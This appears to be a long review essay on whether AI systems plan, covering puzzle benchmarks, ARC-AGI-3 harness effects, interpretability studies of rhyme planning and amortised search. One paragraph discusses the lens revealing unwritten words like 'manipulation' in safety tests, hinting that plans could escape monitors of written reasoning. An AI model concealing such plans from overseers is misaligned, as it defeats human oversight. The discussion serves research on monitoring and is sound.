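In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models fail completely once puzzles become complex enough. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for 3 disks and 1,023 for 10.

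In another puzzle, River Crossing, several pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which retested both puzzles, describes two other findings. Past the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although one would expect a system that searches for solutions to do more work on harder problems. On the simplest puzzles, models that didn't reason at length often did better than those that did. Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, but it didn't help.

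*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The researchers who ran the test had included such puzzles and marked every answer as a failure, so a perfect planner would have scored zero on them.

The other main objection was about long answers. If a model writes each token correctly with probability p and can't fix mistakes, its chance of writing T correct tokens is p^T. For 10,000 tokens, p = 0.9999 gives less than 37 percent, and p = 0.999 gives less than 0.005 percent. The *Comment* uses this formula to show what strict grading implies, but objects that the formula doesn't account for a model's ability to recognise its own limits and adapt. An answer can also be too long for a model to write out. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or more than 160,000 tokens at five tokens a move,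 which was more than most models at the time could write in one answer.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. Neither the impossible puzzles nor the length of the answer can explain why the failures start there. They also gave the models an algorithm for a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, and report that this didn't help either.

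The Tower of Hanoi results are weak evidence about whether models can plan. To move n disks, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and puts the others back on top of it. A few lines of code can produce every move this way without comparing possible moves. A model that goes wrong after hundreds of moves has trouble following a long procedure accurately, which is a real weakness but a different one from poor planning. River Crossing with three pairs is a better test, because the obvious moves often break the rule and the solver has to look for others. Failures on it suggest that the models of early 2025 were poor at checking constraints as they planned. They don't establish a lasting limit on reasoning models, since within months GPT-5 was writing valid plans for far larger problems.

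Output limits still complicate newer tests. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) allows each model 2,048 tokens per answer. If each action takes ten tokens, that is enough for about 200 actions with no reasoning. A model that normally reasons at length might fail under that limit even if it could solve the problem with more tokens.

### Games without instructions

These puzzles all come with rules, but ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to try things, work out the rules and the goal, and then find a way to reach the goal. A model therefore has to build the world model that a PDDL file would have supplied. People can solve all of the games.

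When the benchmark came out, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. These scores come from the benchmark's official setup, which treats all companies' models alike.

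OpenAI also advertised a score of 99.9 percent for the same model. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information the model keeps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

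The 99.9 percent can't be compared with the 0.50 percent from March, because both the model and the test conditions changed. The conditions alone can make a large difference. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company then tripled the model's scores by keeping the reasoning and condensing old context.

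Newer models score higher on both harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on the Standard harness in December, with 81.2 percent to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 percent. The order changes with what information the models are allowed to keep. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with an adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72 percent in ARC Prize's list of results, which appears to give each model's best score on any harness.

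Neither harness is simply the right one for judging planning. A player who forgets the reasons for each move has to rediscover the plan every turn unless it is in the notes, so a low Standard score may reflect poor note-taking. GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent with the adapter at every level of reasoning effort, but between 17.5 and 62.7 percent on the Standard harness. Most of the gap between the harnesses therefore seems to come from memory rather than from how much the model thinks about each move.

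The Standard scores also provide a version of Garfinkel's test, which checks whether a system with fixed weights does better when it thinks for longer. They rose from 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort to 38.6 at medium and 62.7 at the maximum, but the model scored 35.2 percent with effort set to "none", higher than at low effort. The improvement doesn't show what the extra reasoning consists of.

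The records of the games give better evidence. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes described a game's objects, rules and controls in a compact shorthand, and sometimes listed several changes to make in order. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Trial and error in the game would have taken many more, so Astra must have worked out much of what to do before acting, either by predicting the effects of its moves or by recognising a familiar kind of puzzle. The lists of actions in its notes don't show which it did, because they usually leave out the alternatives.

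For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning to find where that reasoning went wrong. Researchers could use the same method to identify games that a model won for the wrong reasons.

Astra planned most clearly when it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. It also wrote search algorithms for other games. A much smaller model, in the entry that won a June contest prize, also played by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026). When such a program tries out routes in a model of the maze and picks one that avoids the guards, the system as a whole plans as clearly as AlphaGo does.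 But the lookahead happens in ordinary code, so a win in this setup is not evidence that the model could have found the route without running code.

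## Do language models settle on later words before they write them?

When GPT-6 Astra writes a program to search a maze, anyone can read the program to see how it looks ahead. Lookahead inside the network is much harder to see. Developers train a language model to predict the next token and score each prediction separately, so training may not seem to reward a network for working on its tenth word while it writes its first.

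A language model runs a forward pass at each token, and attention heads in later passes can read the activations from earlier ones. When the network gets the tenth word wrong during training, the correction also changes how it processes the earlier words it used for that prediction. Training can therefore reward a computation at the first word that only helps predict the tenth.

### Preparation and breadcrumbs

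Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give two explanations for why activations at one token help with later ones. In "pre-caching", the network computes information that doesn't help predict the next token because it will help with later ones. With "breadcrumbs", the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and that information happens to be useful later too.

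"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether models do "pre-caching", which means computing information at one token because it will help predict later ones. The alternative is that the information a model computes to predict the next token also happens to be useful later. To distinguish the two, the paper trains "myopic" models, in which errors on later tokens can't change how the model learns to compute at earlier ones. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but it never learns to prepare them for later use. If pre-caching matters, the myopic model should predict worse than a normally trained one.

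Wu and colleagues first used an artificial task in which preparation clearly helps. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch z, which is 0 or 1. The correct answer is

y_n = z_n · [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) · x_n

The answer is the current number when the switch is off, and the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. The sine of the current number never helps with the current answer, but ordinary two-layer networks learned to calculate it as soon as the number appeared. They did so even when the switch was on only one time in a hundred, so that each sine had about a 90 percent chance of never being needed. Their errors ranged from 0.003 to 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for the myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero.

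On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. In a 124-million-parameter network with the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, myopic training raised the prediction loss (lower is better) from 3.28 to 3.40. A version that couldn't read anything from earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so breadcrumbs alone provide most of the benefit of context. The myopic network was slightly better at the start of a text, because it could use all its computation for the next token, but fell behind as the text went on. In the Pythia family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, preparation mattered more in larger models.

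Even the largest of these models is tiny by 2026 standards, and they all trained on stretches of 64 tokens, which are too short for a network to learn to prepare for the next paragraph. Pre-caching also isn't planning in itself. The network in the artificial task calculates sines because it may need them later, but it doesn't choose between actions.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches a rhyme

Rhyme is a better test, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and make sense, and the words before it have to lead up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

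The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. To check, they built a more readable stand-in for the network, with 30 million features, and traced which features contributed to "rabbit". Some important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" had activated features for its rhyme sound, which in turn activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

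The stand-in only approximates the real network, so Lindsey and colleagues also changed activations in the model itself. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model much more likely to end the line with another rhyme, such as "habit". It also changed the middle of the line, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The original wording, "like a starving", leads up to an animal, and the tracing showed that the "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like".

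At the line break, researchers also added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, and suppressed the two candidates. The model then ended the line with "green", which didn't belong there. The same change at other tokens had no effect.

In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted either "green" or "rabbit" and report that the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The line no longer rhymes, but it leads naturally to its last word. (One of the successes they list for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include near misses.)

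The 70 percent figure measures how often an inserted word takes effect, not how often the model plans by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may sometimes improvise. The researchers present their examples as proof that the mechanism exists, and say their methods give a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

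In Carlsmith's terms, the model uses knowledge of which words can lead to which others, which is a modest version of condition (a). The evidence for (b) is weaker. Two candidate rhymes are active together, and another can take over when the researchers suppress "rabbit", much as one path wins out over another in the Sokoban network. But these experiments don't show that the model predicts what line each candidate would produce and picks the better one. The "rabbit" features might simply be stronger because the first line mentions a carrot.

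### What counts as planning a word

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that researchers have used the word "planning" too loosely. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can easily predict its future tokens, although the task requires no planning. They therefore require a representation of a later word or concept to have two effects. It must cause the model to write that word or concept, which they call forward planning, and it must cause the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit, which they call backward planning.

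A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas", and that representation may later lead it to write "Austin". Hanna and Ameisen would count this as planning only if the representation also helped to produce "is". That is unlikely, because a model can predict "is" without representing the city that comes next.

In their simplest test, the next word does depend on the later one. The model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", and if it is going to write "accountant", it should write "an" first. They tested five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. About three quarters of the nouns in the test take "a", so the nouns that take "an" are more informative. The largest model got more than 80 percent of these right, the two smallest always wrote "a", and the models in between improved with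 size.

Another test began, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left." Some of the smaller models could work out that one dog remained but didn't use that number in time to choose the right verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that represented the planned noun and were active just before the article. Setting these features to zero made models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features did not help. The smaller models therefore seem to have parts of the same mechanism but often don't activate them strongly enough.

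The researchers tested whether an "accountant" feature pushes directly towards "an" simply because the two often occur together. When they boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the benefit of boosting them mostly disappeared, so the effect seems to pass through other features that select the article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but Hanna and Ameisen found similar results for "is 1", where they consider that explanation much less plausible.

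Wu and colleagues would not count this as pre-caching. The representation of "accountant" helps predict the next token, so even a myopic model could learn to compute it. Their finding that small models do little pre-caching is therefore compatible with latent planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it.

### Rhymes in open models

Choosing "an" means looking only one word past it, while a rhyme may be a whole line away. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time and at least a matching vowel about 80 percent.

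The larger models usually began the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, features that represent the approaching end of a line became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. The rhyme sound then passed to the second line and helped select the last word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise in a similar way.

The features for the rhyme sound were nevertheless already active at the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed them there and boosted those for another sound. The 14B model then wrote an exact rhyme for the new sound in about 40 percent of cases. The rest of the line changed too, so they tested whether the new wording led up to the new rhyme.

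Suppose the first line ends in "stayed" and the researchers steer the model towards rhymes with "night", so it writes a new second line. They remove the last word from both the new line and the original second line, then have the steered model complete each. If the new line had been leading up to "night", the model should find a rhyme for "night" more often when completing that line. It found one about equally often with either line. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward in couplets but do little backward planning.

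The researchers did find occasional planning over shorter distances. Some features prepare the model to write a specific word, such as "night", just before it writes "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in simple stories, larger models more often produced a whole phrase that suited the word. These features appeared in only a small minority of the couplets.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion in *What's the Plan?*, where they call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They tested 23 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their definition of implicit planning also has a forward and a backward part.

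To turn rhymes with "sick" into rhymes with "pain", for example, researchers averaged a language model's activations over 85 first lines with each rhyme and subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations at a single token. After a first line ending in "reddish brick", one model normally ended the second with "enduring every trick". Steering it this way made "enduring sun and rain" the more likely ending. For most models, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering.

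Maar and colleagues then tested for backward planning by giving the model only the second line, without its last word, and having it supply that word. Without the first line, the model had no cue to rhyme. If the second line had been leading up to the rhyme, the model should often produce that rhyme again. All 23 models did so more often than chance, and they reproduced the new rhyme from lines written under steering about as reliably as they reproduced the original rhyme from ordinary lines.

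They found a similar effect with articles. Steering a model at the end of a question so that it answered "heart" instead of "eye" also made it write "a" more often and "an" less often. This too was consistent across the models.

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text the information about the rhyme is located and whether the models use it there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

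Probes on the activations at the line break predicted the rhyming word fairly well, although it was on average eight tokens away. In ordinary text, similar probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from how common each token is. To test whether the line break was special, Ma and Rui compared the line-break probes with others trained on activations one token later. The gap between them grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest, while in the smaller Qwen and Llama models it was indistinguishable from zero.

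They then used activation patching, as in the chess study. For example, they copied activations from a first line ending in "fear" into the same line ending in "fright" and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position. Each figure comes from 100 completions.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
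|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The high figures for the last word don't show planning. Replacing every layer's activations there amounts to changing the word, so a model that improvises and looks back for a rhyme at the last moment would give the same result. The figures for the line break are more informative. Probes could read the rhyme at that position in several models, but only Gemma-3 27B relied substantially on the information stored there.

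Ma and Rui traced how information moved through Gemma-3 27B by patching one layer at a time. Changing the last word had a large effect in the early layers, but the effect fell sharply around layer 30. At about the same depth, changes at the line break began to have an effect, and at layer 33 these changes switched the rhyme 63 percent of the time. The model had apparently copied the information it needed from the word to the line break.

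Five attention heads do most of this copying. Patching any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, but changing only what these five carried over from the last word switched the rhyme 57 percent of the time. Patching random sets of heads never switched it. But all the patching used only five pairs of first lines, and at layer 33 the switch rate ranged from 40 to 90 percent between pairs.

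### Which conflicts are real

Ma and Rui's measurements largely agree with those of Maar and colleagues, although they seem to contradict the claim that planning is universal. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3 27B and Gemma-2 9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2. If both studies are right, storing the rhyme at the line break doesn't depend on size alone, since Gemma-2 9B does it and a 70-billion-parameter model does not.

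Their disagreement is mostly about what counts as evidence. Maar and colleagues treat successful steering at the last word as a sign of forward planning. But steering often worked best in the early layers, where the activations still mostly represent the word the model has just read, so changing them may be much like changing the word. The better evidence for their claim is that the second line, on its own, makes the rhyme easier to guess.

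A model may plan without storing anything at the line break. Halfway through the second line, it could look back at the rhyme word and choose its next words to lead up to the rhyme. Ma and Rui measured where the rhyme information comes from, not whether the line leads up to the rhyme, so their negative results don't rule out backward planning in the other models. The positive result for Gemma-3 27B doesn't establish backward planning either, because a model could copy the rhyme sound to the line break and not use it until the last word.

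The conflicting results on backward planning in Qwen-3 are harder to reconcile. Maar and colleagues report backward planning in every model, while Hanna and Ameisen find little in couplets. The tests may explain part of the difference. Hanna and Ameisen were still pushing the model towards the new rhyme when it chose the last word, and a strong push could hide a small benefit provided by the wording. Maar and colleagues removed both the push and the first line, which makes such a benefit easier to detect.

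Both results would also make sense if models shape only the last few words. "Rain" is easy to guess from "enduring sun and", but the model could have settled on it after writing "enduring". In Gemma-2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line. These heads usually influence the next token only towards the end of the second line, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding of short phrases like "in the night". Researchers could check by removing one, three or five words from the same lines and seeing when the rhyme can no longer be guessed better than chance.

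The results for "a" and "an" conflict less than they appear to. Maar and colleagues tested whether changing the coming noun affects the article at all, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model gets the article right by itself. A small model can respond to a changed noun and still usually get "an" wrong. The coding study of Gemma-2-2B, in which the model improvised on a rhyme, also used a strict test.

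A model may represent the sound it needs to rhyme with "fright" without having chosen between "night", "light" and "sight". The steering and patching experiments on open models changed the rhyme sound, whereas Lindsey and colleagues' experiments on Haiku changed individual words, so the Haiku experiments are better evidence that a model sometimes settles on a word a whole line in advance. The open models clearly carry the rhyme sound forward and often prepare the last few words, but the evidence that they build a whole line around a chosen word is much weaker.

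How far ahead a model prepares probably also depends on what it was trained to do. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimates how much information a network's activations contain about tokens it will write later. On text from a formal grammar, this information was mainly about the next few tokens. On a task called PF-Long, where it helps to work backwards from the end, the activations also contained a comparatively large amount of information about tokens further ahead. Like probes, these measurements don't show whether the network uses the information, but they are a reason not to assume that the short horizon in couplets is a general limit.

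### Unwritten words in larger models

Anthropic has since studied larger Claude models with a different method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the "Jacobian lens", which identifies words that a model is disposed to write, either next or later. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens finds a pattern of activation that makes the word more likely, on average across a thousand texts. Most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

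In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". It showed the rest of "crookedly" only in the last layers. The model was doing a calculation that was unrelated to its next token and appeared nowhere in its text.

These patterns also affect what the model writes. When asked to think of a sport, the model represented "soccer" just before answering. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", it answered "rugby". In another test, they inserted the pattern for "lightning" while the model was reading a question about whether it had detected an implanted thought. The model named lightning only when it reached the part of its answer where it had to report the thought. So a word can stay available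 over many tokens and influence the text only when it becomes relevant.

According to Anthropic, when researchers prevent Claude from using these patterns, it still speaks fluently, recalls simple facts and uses correct grammar, but it loses more complex abilities. If that is right, choosing "an" before "accountant" may depend little on whatever the model uses to reason in several steps. It might instead be part of writing fluently and automatically, and so be weak evidence of more ambitious planning.

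In safety tests, the lens also showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's text expressed no such thoughts. These examples are closer than rhymes to what worries people about latent planning, because anyone who monitors only a model's written reasoning could miss a plan it doesn't write down. But a single word is weak evidence of what the model intends to do. The model could be considering manipulation, or it could have recognised that someone in the test was attempting it.

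### From a rhyme to a strategy

Planning a rhyme differs from high-level planning in more than length. To end a line with "rabbit", a model needs to know which words lead naturally to it. To plan an attack in StarCraft, it would have to predict how an opponent will respond, and to plan the structure of a large program, it would have to predict what later changes will require. In both cases it would also have to arrange many actions that depend on one another. Mistakes can also be harder to fix than in a poem, where the poet can repair a bad start halfway through the line. A StarCraft player who builds the wrong army may have lost the game by the time she finds out.

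Rhyming doesn't require a general ability to plan either. Maar and colleagues note that much simpler programs than language models have written passable rhymed verse. They also found that the attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma-2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets, and expect models to learn planning task by task, starting with the tasks that are most common or most important in their training. Learning to prepare a rhyme may therefore not help a model design software.

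The experiments show that a network trained to predict the next token can take later tokens into account. Newport therefore needs a different reason for his claim that feedforward models can never simulate the consequences of their actions. But planning a rhyme doesn't involve simulating anything outside the text, so these results don't show that he is wrong about the abilities he had in mind.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the usual way of training language models may put little pressure on them to plan. A model learning from existing text continues from the correct word at every step, whatever it predicted. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still continues from "an", so the mistake does not make "accountant" any harder to reach. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, and a bad early choice can spoil the whole answer, so Hanna and Ameisen think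 models trained this way may face more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions generally scored higher on planning than versions without that training. This fits the suggestion, but such training often includes imitation as well as reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

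## Can a system act well over a long horizon without planning?

In principle, a system can act well over a long horizon without planning. The table of StarCraft actions would do so, but it is impossibly large. A trained network is more practical and can learn some of what a planner would work out while acting. It is still unclear how much a network can learn this way and what resources that would take.

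### Storing the results of search

If a game has 10 possible moves on every turn, looking six turns ahead means checking 10^6, or a million, lines of play. A program that checks a thousand lines a second needs about 17 minutes for one move, while a trained network can produce a move after a single evaluation. Developers may still have to run searches, but they can do so beforehand on a large sample of positions and train the network to predict the results. Researchers call this amortised planning, because it spreads the computation used for the search over all the moves the network will make. The method works only if the network's predictions are also good in positions that nobody searched.

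*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tests this in chess. The researchers took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine at the time, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken one machine about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, runs once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest estimate.

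In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895. It also solved 95.4 percent of a set of puzzles, finding every move of the solution in each. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised the answers.

The table shows how it did against other programs. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. The tournament ratings are on a different scale from the rating against people.

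| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish's evaluations | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

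The network learned much of Stockfish's skill, but not all of it. It is rated 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish used to train it, so it would score only about 9 percent in games against that version. Search also adds more than 400 points each to the ratings of AlphaZero's and Leela's value networks.

The network had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish's labels in the training data gave every forced checkmate the same value, 100 percent, whether it took three moves or thirty. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. The longer line would still win if the network followed it to the end, but the network has no record of its earlier moves and may switch to a different winning line on each turn. Ruoss and colleagues therefore used Stockfish's choice of move whenever the network rated its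 five best moves as more than 99 percent certain to win and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this. As a result, the grandmaster rating includes some help from search.

A network that stores the results of search may also look ahead itself, as Leela's network seems to. Ruoss and colleagues measured how well their network plays but didn't examine how it arrives at its estimates. They suggest that a transformer might learn to carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers, and networks with more layers generally played better, up to about 16. So the experiment shows that a program can play chess very well without a search procedure written by programmers, but it doesn't rule out lookahead within the network.

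Stored judgement can even identify outcomes too distant for search to find. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela, using a transformer, was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break into. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated its position as far better. For over 100 moves it put its chance of winning at roughly 99 percent or higher, but the game ended in a draw. Leela also searches during play, so the game was not a pure test of stored judgement against search. But a network can learn to recognise positions in which an attack will never succeed, which searching a few more moves ahead doesn't reveal.

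### The price of storing more

If a network can store the results of search, more training should reduce the need to search during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied how much they searched when they played.

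On the 9×9 board, ten times as much computation in training replaced about fifteen times as much during play. A program that needs 225 units of computation per move could play equally well with 15 after ten times as much training, and with one after a hundred times as much. This pattern holds until the program evaluates only one position per move. Jones was surprised that training could so easily substitute for computation during play, because he had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play in all the positions that might come up.

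The trade is more worthwhile the more often the system will act. Training takes the same amount of computation whether the program then plays one game or a billion, so storing skill makes more sense for a robotaxi fleet than for a decision that someone will face once.

The answer also depends on how hard the task is. Each additional row and column on the Hex board multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven. In Hex, ten times the training raised a program's rating by about 500 points, while search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating in Go. If Go followed the same trend as Hex, the network would need roughly 18,000 times as much training to play as well without search. Nobody has shown that it does, but the figure suggests how replacing search with more training could be practical on a small board and impractical in a harder game.

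These networks all learned from search, as AlphaGo Zero's did, so the results don't show that a system could become this strong without a planner to learn from. Learning this way also requires good search, which the failed attempt in *AlphaStar Unplugged* lacked.

### Where stored skill should fail

A stored policy should do worst in situations unlike those it learned from. Most of the chess network's test positions were new to it, but they came from the same website as its training games and so resembled positions it had seen. Its training would help it much less in a position with five knights on each side. A search program can still apply the rules there, although its evaluations may be poor too.

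Changing the rules should make the difference clearer. If pawns could move backwards, a programmer could add the new moves to Stockfish's rules, and its search would include them in the next game. Stockfish would misjudge some quiet positions, because its evaluation network learned from ordinary chess, but its search would find captures by retreating pawns. The network without search would still use estimates based on pawns never retreating.

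The same applies to new goals, such as winning without ever losing the queen. A search program can treat every line that loses the queen as a defeat. The stored estimates measure only how likely the player is to win by any means, so they don't show which winning lines keep the queen.

Engineers can prepare a network for new goals by training it on many goals and including the current one in its input. The delivery robot could learn this way to visit places in any order it is given. Ten places and six stops make a million possible errands, but the robot needs only ten habits, one for getting to each place, and can then work through the list one stop at a time.

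An errand that offers a choice is harder. If the robot can either collect a parcel from the harbour or get two signatures in the town centre, it does best if it knows which is more likely to succeed. The more such choices there are, the harder it is to store a good answer for each without also storing information about how the world works.

### The case that general agents need world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

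The theorem also assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change over time. It further assumes that the agent always sees the true state and never chooses at random.

Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

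|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.10 of the truth for an agent that can handle goals of depth 51, and within 0.05 for depth 201. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its world. This holds even for an agent that often fails, as long as the goals are long enough.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the delivery robot's bridge is a drawbridge that is open to traffic on 70 percent of approaches, and an observer wants to learn this from the robot. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can flash its left light and then find the bridge open at most six times in ten approaches, or flash its right light and then find it open more than six times. The robot can't influence the bridge, so its only decision is which light to flash. The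 bridge has a 65 percent chance of being open more than six times, so a competent robot flashes right. If the observer changes the number from six to seven, the chance of "at most seven" is 62 percent, so the robot flashes left.

The observer can infer from the switch between six and seven that the bridge is typically open seven times in ten. More approaches make the estimate more precise. By doing the same for every action in every state, the observer can reconstruct all the probabilities without looking inside the robot.

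Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### A world model is not yet a plan

The robot could have learned all its bets as habits. If its trainers offered the bets thousands of times and rewarded it for winning, it would learn to flash right for six and left for seven. An observer can put these habits together and infer that the bridge is open about 70 percent of the time, but the robot never has to calculate that number or use it to predict anything. Its bets therefore don't show that it meets Carlsmith's condition (a). Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy contains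 a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

Their definition of "world model" is precise but easy to meet. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and that people can regard even an action policy as implicitly containing a world model.

The number of possible goals gives a better argument for planning. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that this number grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent could have practised only a tiny fraction of them. If it still does well at goals it has never met, it probably works out at least some of its answers when it is given the goal. This argument seems quite convincing, but it relies on facts about the agent's training and memory, and the theorem assumes nothing about either.

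The result also has little bearing on agents with short-term goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to achieve goals on its next step, an observer can't recover even rough probabilities from its choices. Such an agent has to know which turn is most likely to take it to the pharmacy, but not whether that turn works 90% or 20% of the time.

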